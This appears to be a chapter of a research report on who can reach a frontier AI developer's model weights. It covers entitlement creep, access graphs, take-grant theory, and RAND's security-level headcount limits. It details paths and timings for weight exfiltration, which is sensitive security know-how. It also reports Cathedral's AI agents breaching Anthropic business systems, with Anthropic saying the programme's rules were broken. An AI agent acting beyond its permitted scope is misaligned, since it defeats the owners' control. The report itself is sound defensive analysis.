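- The approved code on those hosts can output answers but not weights.
- The person can't change that code, the attestation rules or the permissions on the key.
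- The person can't open the machines without supervision.

Someone who manages the hypervisor from another city could meet all four conditions, but a technician who works alone among the machines fails the last one. To address this, the draft SL5 standard suggests having at least two specially vetted people present at all times and escorting everyone else, including outside repair staff. This makes it much harder to install a device unnoticed, but the escorts must then be on the list too.

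For the fictional developer, whether each of the 18 newly counted people can come off the list depends on what they do. Those who administer hosts remotely could come off if they meet the conditions. Confidential computing makes no difference for those who look after stored backups, and they could come off only if they have no way to use the key. If all 18 qualified, the headcount would fall from 115 to 97. The 12 standing holders would remain either way, since they can open the files without accessing a host's memory.

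The developer should keep a list of everyone it removes from the count for this reason and publish both totals, because a newly discovered flaw could suddenly make the lower one wrong. Attackers may not need physical access to exploit such a flaw. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract one of the basic secrets that an older AMD server processor's protection depends on.

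## How does access accumulate after it is no longer needed?

The counts so far cover a single month. Most of them grow if no one intervenes, because employees complain about missing permissions but not about extra ones. The resulting build-up of permissions that people no longer need is called *entitlement creep*.

The simplest cause is a change of job. Microsoft's 2021 white paper *A new approach to achieve least privilege at cloud scale* describes an engineer who changes teams and a contractor who leaves a project, both of whom keep their old access roles. The engineer's new manager requests the permissions she needs now, but her old manager has no reason to review the ones she already has, so after three moves she may hold the permissions of four teams.

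Accounts can also keep their permissions after a project ends. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found accounts with excessive permissions left over from completed projects in more than 85% of organisations. Permissions granted in an emergency can last just as long. For example, if an inference cluster fails at night, an administrator might give the engineer on duty full control of the weight store. Once the cluster works again, the administrator may leave that permission in place because removing it carries a small risk of breaking the cluster.

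Access can also spread without anyone granting it to a particular person. Suppose a developer wants its 14-person data-cleaning team to read the training logs, so it adds the team to the training group, which can already read them. If that group can also open checkpoints, 14 more people can now read the weights, even though the permission list on the weight store hasn't changed.

People can gain access to new models through permissions written for old ones. A cloud permission can contain a *wildcard*, a symbol that stands for anything, so a rule that covers every file in the "models" folder will also cover any model saved there later. A researcher approved to study a small model in 2024 might therefore be able to read the weights of a far more dangerous one in 2026, although nobody considered whether she should.

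Even the cloud company can widen access by accident. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) report in *Permissions on the Loose* that in December 2021, Amazon's cloud service added permission to read stored files to a ready-made policy that was meant to show only metadata.

Leftover permissions matter most when an outsider takes over an account. Microsoft's white paper cites a 2019 breach at a large US bank, in which a hacker exploited a cloud role with more permissions than it needed and exposed the personal data of millions of customers. The bank paid more than $80 million in fines.

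### Grants multiplied by duration

When as many people lose access each month as gain it, the number of holders stays constant and follows a simple formula:

**standing holders = new grants per month × average number of months a grant lasts**

The fictional developer grants two people access each month. If access lasts six months, 2 × 6 = 12 people hold it at any time. If it lasts 24 months, 2 × 24 = 48 people do, at the same rate of granting. If each person is 99.9% trustworthy, the chance that at least one of them causes a leak is about 1.2% with 12 holders and 4.7% with 48, by Nevo's formula.

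A grant here means one person gaining access, so adding a team of 14 to the training group counts as 14 grants. If access is granted twice a month and never removed, the number of holders keeps growing by 24 a year.

A change in the length of grants takes time to affect the total. Suppose the developer starts issuing 24-month grants today, while the old ones still end on schedule. For the first six months, two people join the list each month and two leave, so the total stays at 12 and a team that watches only that number would miss the change. The total then grows by two a month and reaches 48 two years after the decision.

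Even if few grants are forgotten, they can make up much of the access list. Suppose two people are granted access each month. Eleven out of every 12 grants end after six months, as intended, and the twelfth is forgotten and lasts five years. The average duration is then 10.5 months, and the number of holders eventually reaches 21. Nine of those 21 people should already have lost their access.

### Measuring creep

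The most common measure is the share of entitlements that nobody has used for 90 days. In *Activity based access control in heterogeneous environments*, a patent belonging to the security company CloudKnox, Parimi and Cherukuri (2019) give the example of two administrators with five keys each. One uses two keys and the other uses one, so 70% of the keys go unused. The calculation should leave out entitlements granted less than 90 days ago, because they cannot have gone unused for that long.

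This measure counts access as needed if someone uses it. An engineer who opens the weight files every week out of habit appears to need them, even if a hardened interface would serve her equally well. A thief who uses a dormant account makes it look active. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI agents will inherit permissions that employees have but never use. If the agents then start using them, the unused share will also fall, even though the danger has grown.

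The median age of entitlements shows whether access is generally short-lived, but it is a poor measure of the worst cases. If all the fictional developer's grants last six months, the median age on any given day is three months. In the example with forgotten grants, the median is only a little over five months, even though the oldest grant is almost five years old. The developer should also report the age of the oldest grant.

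Time to removal after a job change measures one cause of access creep directly, but it covers only completed removals. Suppose five people with access to the weights change teams in January. Three lose their access after two days, and the other two still have it in June. The average time to removal is two days, which leaves out the two people who matter most. The report should therefore include removals that are still pending and how long each has been pending.

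The number of accounts belonging to departed staff should be zero, and any other figure needs an immediate explanation. But this count leaves out everyone who changed jobs within the company, and deleting an account may not delete everything attached to it. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* page for its permissions product says that one older type of administrator role remains after its user is deleted, so the customer has to remove it separately. A former employee may also remember a shared password or have kept a copy of a key.

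### How many permissions go unused?

Most of the published figures come from companies that sell tools for removing permissions. Microsoft's 2021 report drew on risk assessments at more than 150 organisations and found that over 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, based on more than 500 assessments, found that 1% of permissions were in use. It also found that over 60% of all identities, and over 80% of software identities, had used none of their permissions in the past 90 days. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* found that 2% of permissions were in use, based on 209 million identities counted in 2023.

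These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because they mainly show that companies grant very broad roles. The three largest cloud services together offer more than 40,000 permissions, so an administrator who is entitled to all of them and uses 400 is using about 1%. The percentages don't measure how many people could lose their access altogether without anyone noticing.

StrongDM's *Mastering Least Privilege* (2024) analyzed 225 companies and found that 85% of credentials with elevated privileges had gone unused for 90 days. At that rate, about ten of the fictional developer's 12 standing holders would not have used their access to the weights in three months. Oso and the security company Cyera studied 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications. Workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days and opened 9% of the sensitive data available to them.

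University researchers Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined which permissions software needs, rather than which it uses. They took 789 applications for Amazon's cloud from public code repositories and compared the permissions each one's source code required with those its programmers had granted. The average application had about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two. Only 47.7% of the applications had any excess permissions, however, so the average is misleading by itself. Applications that used wildcards had an average overprivilege ratio 274 times as high as the rest.

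One example is a task-management program with five functions that all have the same six permissions, though each needs only one. The function that lists tasks can therefore also delete them, and an intruder who took it over could wipe the records. The functions had these extra permissions from the first day, so removing old permissions faster would not have prevented the problem.

None of these studies looked at access to model weights, which developers presumably guard more closely than ordinary business data. They are good evidence that unused access is normal where nobody tries to remove it, but a poor basis for estimating how much unused access a particular AI company has.

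### The Permission Creep Index

Microsoft bought CloudKnox in 2021 and turned its software into a product called Entra Permissions Management. The product gave each identity a score from 0 to 100, the Permission Creep Index, which combined two things:

**index = f(unused high-risk permissions, resources the identity can reach)**

Microsoft's *View key statistics and data about your authorization system* classified index scores up to 33 as low, 34 to 67 as medium and 68 or more as high. Microsoft's descriptions of the index name the inputs but don't specify the function *f*, so an outsider could not recalculate a score.

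CloudKnox's patent does contain a full formula, for something it calls an excessive privilege risk score:

**score = users × (permissions to read settings + 2 × permissions to change settings + 2 × permissions to access application data)**

If 12 users each had three permissions of the first kind, one of the second and two of the third, the score would be 12 × (3 + 2 + 4) = 108. The patent presents this formula as one simple possibility among many. The formula may have little to do with the product's index, because it counts every permission a user has, including those in daily use.

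The index had serious weaknesses as a measure of access to model weights. Someone who used all their permissions and could reach only a few resources scored low, even if one of those resources was the complete weights of a frontier model. It is also unclear how the index treated permission to read, which is the permission a thief would want for weights. Microsoft's guide described high-risk permissions as including the power to modify or delete information and didn't mention reading it, but Microsoft's 2023 report used a broader definition that covered data leaks.

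Customers could also exclude identities from the calculation. To do this, Microsoft's *Phase 2* guide to the product recommended tagging the accounts of administrators who were expected to have very broad powers. A second tag kept inactive identities that the customer still needed out of a separate report. The tags kept accounts the customer already knew about from cluttering the results, but a company could also lower its score by tagging its most powerful accounts without changing their permissions.

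Microsoft retired the product in autumn 2025. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analysis firm, noted that Microsoft had no direct replacement and suggested that few customers had adopted the product, so its retirement is weak evidence against the index. Microsoft at first planned to keep the index in another product, Defender for Cloud, but announced in December 2025 that it was dropping the index there too, in favour of recommendations based on activity. Defender now looks for role assignments unused for 90 days and skips identities created within that period. It no longer checks the identities of servers and serverless functions in Amazon's cloud for inactivity, so a developer that relied on Defender there could miss dormant service accounts with access to the weights.

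### Periodic reviews and automatic expiry

In an access review, a manager or system owner receives a list of who has access and decides whether each person should keep it. Reviews work better when they are frequent and careful. Suppose a review happens every *R* months and has a chance *c* of catching each unneeded permission. If needs end at random times, an unneeded permission survives for an average of *R* × (1/*c* − ½) months.

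With a review every six months, reviewers who caught every case of unneeded access would leave it in place for three months on average. Reviewers who caught half the cases at each review would leave it for nine months, and those who caught a fifth would leave it for 27. If the fictional developer's new holders each needed access for six months, the developer would have 18, 30 or 66 standing holders respectively under the grants formula.

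| Chance that a review catches an unneeded permission | Average time it survives | Standing holders |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 months | 2 × (6 + 3) = 18 |
| 50% | 9 months | 2 × (6 + 9) = 30 |
| 20% | 27 months | 2 × (6 + 27) = 66 |

More frequent reviews can leave unneeded access in place for longer if they exhaust the reviewers. If reviews moved from six-monthly to quarterly, but reviewers caught only 25% of unneeded access each time instead of 50%, it would last an average of 10.5 months instead of 9.

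Managers who review access may approve permissions without checking closely whether they are still needed. Users of Anthropic's coding agent paid less attention to each approval request as the requests multiplied. Approving an agent's next command differs from reviewing a colleague's access, but the temptation to approve is similar. A manager who removes a permission may get a complaint within the hour, and can avoid that by keeping everything.

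A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since most of the access may be justified. A developer can test reviewers by adding a few harmless entries that are plainly wrong, such as a test account under the name of someone who left last year. If reviewers remove two of ten such entries, they catch roughly 20% of obvious errors. Reviewers also need to see what each person's access allows and when it was last used. They are more likely to question an entry that reads "can copy the full weights, last did so 14 months ago" than one that reads "member of training group".

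With automatic expiry, access ends on a fixed date unless someone renews it. If people renew only the access they still need, six-month expiry works exactly as well as a perfect six-monthly review, and unneeded access remains in place for an average of three months. Expiry works better than review when nobody is paying attention, because forgotten grants end without anyone having to act. Just-in-time grants work the same way but expire within hours.

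Expiry still fails if renewal is too easy. The holder receives a reminder, clicks a button and keeps the access for another six months. Someone else should therefore review the record of recent use before approving each renewal. Expiry can also interrupt work, particularly when software holds the access. If an inference server's account lost its permission overnight, customers might lose the service, and the engineer who fixed it might be tempted to make the new permission permanent. Warning a named owner well before the expiry date would prevent most of these interruptions.

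A third option is to remove any access that the logs show is unused, which suits software better than people. Microsoft's guide recommended starting with service accounts and other machine identities, because their activity varies less from day to day. Backup accounts are an exception. For most other accounts, the developer could combine the methods by letting access expire on a fixed date, removing it sooner if it goes unused, and asking reviewers to look only at renewals. Reviewers would then have a shorter list and more time for each entry.

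### Deadlines in other industries

Rules in other industries set deadlines for dealing with the same problem. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard applies to businesses that handle card data. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's CIP-004 standard covers access to important computer systems on the electricity grid. New York's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, applies to banks, insurers and other financial companies licensed in the state.

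| | Payment cards | Electric power | New York finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Every six months | Authorisation records every quarter, and the permissions themselves every 15 months | Every year |
| When someone leaves | Immediate removal | Removal of remote access and unescorted entry within 24 hours | Prompt removal |
| When someone changes jobs | No separate deadline | By the end of the day after the company decides the access is unnecessary | No separate deadline |
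| Inactive accounts | Removal or deactivation within 90 days | No separate deadline | No separate deadline |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes the six-month interval used for payment cards. Under the payment card rule, that interval applies to people's accounts, while a business that handles card data sets the interval for software accounts based on its own risk analysis. A developer that copied the payment card rule would have to justify the interval it chose for the service accounts that can read its weights.

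The electricity standard has the longest gap between full reviews but probably deals with job changes fastest, because it doesn't wait for a review to discover them. However, its deadline for removing access runs from the company's decision that the person no longer needs it, so a company that takes six weeks to decide can still comply. An AI developer could prevent this by counting from the transfer date in its personnel records, as Microsoft 365 does.

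When someone leaves on hostile terms, even 24 hours is too long to keep their access active, because copying the weights can take little more than an hour. A developer that plans to dismiss someone with access to the weights should remove their access before telling them.

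## Why can more people reach the weights than the access list shows?

The fictional developer's access list names 12 people who can open its model weights. The counts so far include another 103 people who can reach the weights in other ways. An auditor who checked every name on the list would find all 12 correct but miss the other 103 people.

A developer's *listed access* is all the identities on its official list. Its *effective access* is all the identities that could reach the weights through any chain of permissions they hold. Each chain from an identity to a copy of the weights is an *access path*.

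### Drawing the graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (nodes) and the lines between them (edges). The nodes of an access graph are people, accounts, groups, machines, keys, programs and copies of the weights. Each edge points in one direction and has one of three meanings:

- "Can act as" leads from a person to her own account, and from an account to each group it belongs to.
- "Can change" leads from an engineer to a program she can edit, or from an administrator to a group whose membership he controls.
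- "Can administer" leads from a technician to a host, and so to whatever the host holds in memory.

An identity has effective access to the weights if at least one path leads from it to a copy. Permission to open the files is usually the last step in such a path.

The security team finds these identities by searching backwards from every copy of the weights in its register. It marks each node that has an edge leading to a copy, then each node that has an edge leading to a marked node, and continues until it finds no new nodes. The search follows each edge at most once, so it stays fast even on a graph with millions of edges.

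The search finds only paths to the copies it starts from. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, urges AI companies to keep full inventories of the models they run internally, including versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have trained to misbehave. If one of these versions isn't in the register, the search will miss everyone who can reach only that version.

A simple backward search also assumes that any one edge is enough, which is wrong when a path requires two things at once. For example, an administrator who can copy an encrypted backup still needs the key to read it. The team can give the decrypted backup its own node, which a person reaches only by controlling both the file and the key. It then has to search forwards from each employee, listing everything they control and adding whatever that gives them control of, until there is nothing left to add.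 A computer can still run these searches quickly.

### From 12 people to 120

The fictional developer also has five identity administrators, who run the directory that records which accounts belong to which groups. None of them has permission to open the weights, request a grant, change the code or administer a host, but each can add any account to any group, including their own to the group that can read the weights.

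| People at the fictional developer | How they could reach the weights | People added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing holders | Open the files | 12 | 12 |
| Eligible people | Request a grant, which software approves | 60 | 72 |
| Engineers | Change code that runs under a service account | 25 | 97 |
| Host and backup administrators | Take control of a machine or backup with readable weights | 18 | 115 |
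| Identity administrators | Add themselves to the access group | 5 | 120 |

The access list shows 12 people, but the graph shows that 120 can reach the weights. If each person is 99.9% trustworthy, Nevo's formula gives a leak probability of about 1.2% for 12 people and about 11% for 120. The total of 120 includes only people, so the fictional developer would report its 15 service accounts alongside it.

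The five identity administrators barely change the probability, but they have more power than most of the others because they can also give other people access. They could undo any cut the fictional developer made to its access list.

One total can also change without the other. If the fictional developer removed the 12 standing holders' permission to open the files, its listed access would fall to zero, but its effective access would stay at 120 because those 12 people also administer hosts.

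### How many people can act alone?

If the fictional developer required a second person's approval for every temporary grant and code change, the 60 eligible people and 25 engineers could no longer reach the weights alone. The 12 standing holders, 18 host and backup administrators and five identity administrators, 35 people in total, still could. If each of them is 99.9% likely not to leak the weights, the chance that at least one does is about 3.4%.

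Another useful measure is the smallest number of people who must cooperate to get the weights out. Under the approval rule, 35 people can do it alone, and each of the other 85 needs one other person. The fictional developer should report both groups, because a graph that ignored approvals would show 120 people both before and after the rule was introduced.

When a second person must approve each request, careless approvers can be a larger risk than dishonest ones. Suppose ten other people can approve requests, and each of them is also 99.9% trustworthy. The chance that at least one of the 85 is dishonest is about 8%. If people turn dishonest independently and any two dishonest people would find each other, the chance of a leak with a dishonest approver's help is about 0.08%. But a dishonest engineer doesn't need that help if an honest approver isn't paying attention. If approvers carelessly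 approve a fifth of bad requests, and each dishonest person tries once, the chance of a leak is about 1.6%, or 20 times as high.

The ten approvers belong among the 120 only if they could also reach the weights themselves, but the developer should list them separately because a thief would want to recruit or deceive them. The security team also has to count people rather than accounts, because an engineer with two accounts might be able to approve her own request and so act alone.

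To find the smallest number of people in a company who could reach the weights together, the team can test each person alone and then every pair. A company with 1,000 employees has 499,500 pairs, which a computer can easily check. The same test shows which rule to add next. If changes to the access group also needed a second person's approval, the fictional developer's count would fall from 35 to 30, as long as the identity administrators couldn't switch the rule off or appoint themselves as approvers.

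### Can a computer find every path?

An access graph shows permissions on one day. People may later create accounts, grant permissions or change the rules, so a security team also wants to know whether someone without access could *ever* gain it. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no procedure can answer this for every system.

They described a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing that they might access. Each cell lists the rights that the row's user or program has over the column's item, such as "read" or "own". The table changes only through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, takes a few simple steps, such as adding a right to a cell or creating a new row. One command might let the owner of a file give any user the right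 to read it. A right *leaks* when a command puts it in a cell that did not contain it before.

Harrison and colleagues then showed that such a table can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a row in the table. Rights record the symbol on each square, the machine's position and its current state, and the right "own" links each square to the next. Each move becomes a command, and the table gains a row whenever the machine reaches a new square. One right leaks exactly when the machine enters its final state. A procedure that could predict every leak could therefore predict whether any given program will finish, which mathematicians already knew to be impossible.

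The result rules out a single procedure that works for all systems, but Harrison and colleagues pointed out that particular or restricted systems can still have answers. They gave a procedure for systems in which every command takes only a single step, though they considered such systems too simple to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the analysis of how hard that case is, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. The question also has an answer if nobody can create new users or files, but finding it may take impractically long.

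In their 1976 paper, Harrison and colleagues also suggested removing trusted users from the table before testing for possible leaks. The owner of a file can always give access away, so a test that includes the owner will always report a possible leak. The fictional developer needs the same rule because its identity administrators could add any employee to the access group, and a test that let them do so would count the entire company. The total of 120 includes the five administrators but not everyone they could give access to.

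### A model with a fast answer

In the same year, according to the textbook excerpt O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which a computer can settle the question in time proportional to the system's size. Their *take-grant model* represents permissions as a graph that users can change in only four ways:

- If Ana has the "take" right over an account, she can acquire any right the account holds.
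- If she has the "grant" right over an account, she can give it any right she holds.
- She can create a new user or object and give herself rights over it.
- She can give up rights she has.

Suppose Ana has no permissions on the weights, but a deployment account can read the weights and Ana can take its permissions. She can then give herself read access in one step.

Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* explains why the test is fast. If two users cooperate, a right can pass in either direction along a "take" or "grant" edge between them. Users connected by such edges therefore form an *island*, in which everyone can obtain any right that anyone has. The computer only has to find the islands and check whether certain kinds of path connect them, instead of trying every possible sequence of changes.

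Cooperation is a strong assumption, so *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) examines two harder cases. In a *theft*, someone acquires a right that no original holder gives away. A holder may still help by accident, because Snyder's definition allows a thief to trick the holder into passing on some other permission. The *conspiracy* is the number of users who have to act for a right to reach someone. This number separates the fictional developer's 35 people from its other 85.

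Snyder found a way to calculate the fewest people who would have to conspire to pass a right along a path. For each user, the method lists everything that user can take from or grant to through a chain of edges. It then finds the fewest lists that together cover the whole path, and adds a person wherever two lists meet at a user who has to pass the right on. One user can follow a long chain of "take" edges alone, but another path of the same length might need a different person at almost every step. The number of people is therefore a better guide to the difficulty of a theft than the number of steps.

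The fictional developer's graph is closer to the take-grant model than to the general one. It has a few fixed kinds of edge, and it treats anyone who could change a permission as if they had already done so. These simplifications make the count possible, but the count also includes people who could get access only by breaking a rule or setting off an alarm. The graph doesn't cover new kinds of permission that a cloud company might introduce later, so the developer would have to update it and repeat the search regularly.

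### What Heat-ray found in a real organisation

In *Heat-ray* (2009), Dunagan, Zheng and Simon of Microsoft measured access paths inside one large organisation. Their graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups, connected by about 4.5 million edges. Most edges recorded that an account belonged to a group. Others recorded that an account or group could administer a machine, or that someone had logged in to one.

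Login edges are easy to overlook. A computer usually keeps a token that lets it make requests on behalf of whoever has logged in, so someone who controls the computer can act as that person. If the person administers other machines, the intruder can control those too and repeat the process there. Dunagan and colleagues named this an *identity snowball attack*.

An intruder who controlled any one of 981 machines in a random sample of 1,000 could have gone on to control more than 1,000 other machines. The sample came from machines on which someone had logged in during eight and a half days in March 2007.

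This figure assumed that people would keep logging in to the same machines, which could overstate the risk. So the team also tested the assumption most favourable to the defender, that tokens disappear immediately and no login recurs. In a separate sample of 100 starting machines, the median intruder could still reach more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

Heat-ray, the team's software, suggests which edges to remove. It estimates how many of the shortest paths cross each edge, because removing an edge that many paths share breaks the most paths. It also learns from an administrator's earlier decisions which changes would stop people from doing their jobs. In the first round, the reviewers accepted 78 changes, and the number of dangerous starting machines fell from 981 to 453. After ten rounds, which took less than three hours in total, the number was down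 to 41.

Simpler rules did much worse, even when they could propose a similar number of changes.

| Change to the graph | Starting machines, out of 1,000, with paths to more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Restrict accounts with many logins and many administrative rights to one machine | 776 |
| Remove administrative rights from groups with many members and many machines | 503 |
| Both of these rules | 240 |
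| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

Removing administrative rights from the largest groups, an even simpler rule, achieved little because only 2.4% of the 3,000 largest groups had any such rights. A security team that starts with its largest groups may therefore do a lot of work without closing many paths.

The fall from 981 to 41 is a forecast. The researchers made the changes in the graph, using guidelines they had developed with the organisation's administrators, and didn't measure whether break-ins became less damaging. They also studied only one organisation, because this kind of data shows how to take over an organisation's machines. An AI developer should protect its own access graph for the same reason, and limit how many people can read it.

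Heat-ray tries to protect every machine, but a developer counting access to its weights can start from the weights and search backwards. That search still needs the login edges, which show who logs in to which machine. If help-desk staff can take control of the laptops on which the fictional developer's standing holders open the weights, those staff have effective access too. The total of 120 is right only if the people in it do all their privileged work on separate computers that nobody outside the 120 administers.

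A developer no longer has to write such software from scratch. BloodHound, a free tool released in 2016, maps similar paths through Microsoft's directory service, and Principal Mapper does the same for accounts in Amazon's cloud. Attackers can use these tools too, so defenders have good reason to run them first.

### Twitter's missing step

In July 2020, attackers took over well-known Twitter accounts, including those of Barack Obama and Elon Musk, and used them to ask for bitcoin. Twitter said the attackers had phoned employees and tricked some of them into giving up their login details. Not all of those employees could use the tools that control accounts, but their logins let the attackers learn enough about how Twitter worked internally to target employees who could. The attackers targeted 130 accounts and posted from 45.

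A list of people with access to the tools would have omitted some of the employees the attackers deceived first. Two former employees told reporters at the time that more than 1,000 employees and contractors could use the tools.

Twitter hired Peiter Zatko as head of security after the breach and dismissed him in January 2022. In a whistleblower complaint made public that August, Zatko alleged that about half of the company's staff, thousands of people, had access to its live systems and user data. Twitter called this a false narrative full of inaccuracies and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. It also told CNN that engineering and product staff could access the live platform if they had a specific business justification, and that departments such as finance and sales could not.

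Twitter's reply doesn't contradict Zatko's figure. Half the staff could have had working permissions even if the company told them to use those permissions only with a good reason. Unless software checked the reason before letting anyone in, everyone with the permission had effective access and belongs in the count, however seldom they had a justification for using it.

### Access through other companies

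Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it that same day. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor.

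The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared two weeks later. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic said it was investigating. According to The Next Web, the company said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the vendor's environment.

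The reports describe using a model without holding its weights, which *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) calls black-box access. None of the reports describes a way to reach the weight files, so the group would not belong in a count of people who can.

The case is still relevant to measuring access, because the same method works for any target. To find out who could query Mythos Preview, a team would search backwards from the model's interface instead of the files. The official list would contain the organisations Anthropic had chosen. The graph would also have to include every vendor account that could connect to the interface, even those the vendor had created for other work.

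Ordinary business software creates similar paths. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, under a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed limited access to its sales, HR and IT systems. A Chinese news report, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), said the agents exploited flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales, and reached salary details and internal chats about advanced models.

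Anthropic said that Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, and that the agents never touched the weights or the code of its AI systems. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the *Washington Post*. He considered the problem serious and common to many companies, but thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

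Nothing in these reports suggests that the path could have continued to the weights. Whether such a path exists at a given company depends on how it connects its systems. Personnel software is especially important to check because job records can control access, as they do in Microsoft 365. If a developer's directory automatically adds everyone whose job record places them on the training team to a group that can read the weights, anyone who can edit those records effectively has access too. An access graph that covers only cloud permissions would leave these people out.

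### What a graph leaves out

A graph can contain only the permissions that someone has recorded. If an engineer pastes a service account's key into a chat message, everyone who can read the chat can use that account, but no permission system shows it. Records can also be out of date or false. Heat-ray's data came partly from periodic scans, which could miss recent changes, and an intruder who controlled a machine could have falsified its list of administrators. Comparing the graph with the access logs, as the team does with its list of people, will reveal some of the missing edges.

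Data can also move without any change in permissions. In Bishop's example, someone shows a document to a user who has no authority to read it. A program can likewise expose the weights by saving a copy to a shared folder, so the security team needs edges for where each program can write as well as what it can read.

Bishop also distinguishes a *safe* model from a *secure* system. A model is safe if its rules never let the wrong person obtain a right. The real system is secure only if the software also implements those rules correctly, and an unknown flaw can let someone in where the graph shows no edge. The team can't draw edges for unknown flaws, but it can assume, as Dunagan and colleagues did, that an intruder already controls one machine. The share of ordinary work computers with a path to the weights would be a useful number to track alongside the headcount.

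Deception is harder to include in the graph. The Twitter attackers moved from one employee to the next by using what they had learned about how the company worked, which permissions don't record. If the graph had an edge from each person to every colleague they might persuade, it would connect almost everyone to everyone else.

The graph can also count too many people. A firewall may block a connection that the permissions allow, or an administrator may need a physical security key that stays in a safe. The team should test a sample of paths in a controlled exercise, with permission from the systems' owners, and record what blocked any that failed. It should keep the blocked paths on a separate list, because a change to the firewall could open them.

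The team needs separate records for physical access. It can add buildings, rooms and cabinets as nodes, and use badge permissions as edges from people to the hosts inside. This would include cleaners, guards and repair staff who have no computer account. It would still miss a visitor who follows an employee through a door, because the badge system records only the employee.

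## How many people should have access, and when should a change raise an alarm?

The best-known limits on how many people should have access to a frontier model's weights come from RAND. They belong to SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts output
- 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network
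- 20 people may make copies of the weights

RAND gives no calculation behind these figures and doesn't say whether one person can count towards more than one of them. The limits allow 100 people in total if the 20 who make copies are among the 50 and the 50 are among the 100, or 170 if the groups are separate. It is also unclear whether the limits apply to each model or to the whole company. If they apply to each model, a developer with five models could let a different set of 20 people copy each one, 100 in total.

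There is no numerical limit on administrators of the security controls, although they have the most powerful access. RAND also calls for the security team to grow as a developer becomes more secure. At SL3, the team should have at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger, and at SL4 it should have about 100. Not all of them need control over access to the weights, but a developer that gave the whole team that control by default could have more administrators than people allowed to copy the weights.

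SL3 doesn't let anyone read weight files from an ordinary work computer, so the limit for that kind of access should be zero. At the fictional developer, 72 people can open the weight files or request permission to, and they read them from ordinary work computers. This breaks SL3 even though 72 is below a limit of 100.

### Low tens, or no cut at all

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that hardened interfaces ease this conflict, because researchers who can do their work through one don't need the weight files.

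However, one of those interfaces depends on limits on output, so the limit of 100 people does too. The experts had a heated debate about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful way to prevent theft without much harm to legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm that work.

Later work has not settled how many people should have access. The draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 gives no number. It sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access up to custodian of the weights, and leaves the detailed definitions to a separate framework. At least one custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights. Employers would rescreen custodians every 13 months, rather than every six as RAND suggested for SL3, but would also monitor their work intensively.

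A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers how to protect the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. It builds on the 2024 security levels for weights and says it does not replace them. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged that frontier AI companies were broadly at SL3, but a company can be broadly at that level without keeping to any particular limit on how many people have access. The figures of 100, 50 and 20 are still the ones to debate.

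### How output limits change the value of a headcount

A one-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per weight shrinks to 250 gigabytes at 4 bits. Under RAND's example quota of one gigabyte a month, one researcher would need 250 months to steal it, and 50 working together would need five. The combined quotas of 50 researchers total 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 times the 10 gigabytes that a 1% limit would permit for this model. Staying within that limit would restrict each researcher to about 17 megabytes a month.

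A 17-megabyte quota may be enough for much of the work. RAND estimates that a person can't read more than about 100 bits per second, or about 8 megabytes over 22 eight-hour working days, so the quota would cover about twice what a researcher could read. It wouldn't cover large data sets that researchers want to analyse elsewhere. They would have to analyse those on the protected machines and take out only the results, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest.

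The limits proposed for different security levels also fit together badly for a model of this size.

| Limit in the 2024 study | Output allowed per year | Time to take 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 example: 400 kilobytes an hour from one server | 3.5 GB | 71 years |
| SL3 example: 1% of the weights a year | 10 GB | 25 years |
| SL4 example: 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB | 5 years |
| SL3 example: 50 quotas of one gigabyte a month | 600 GB | 5 months |
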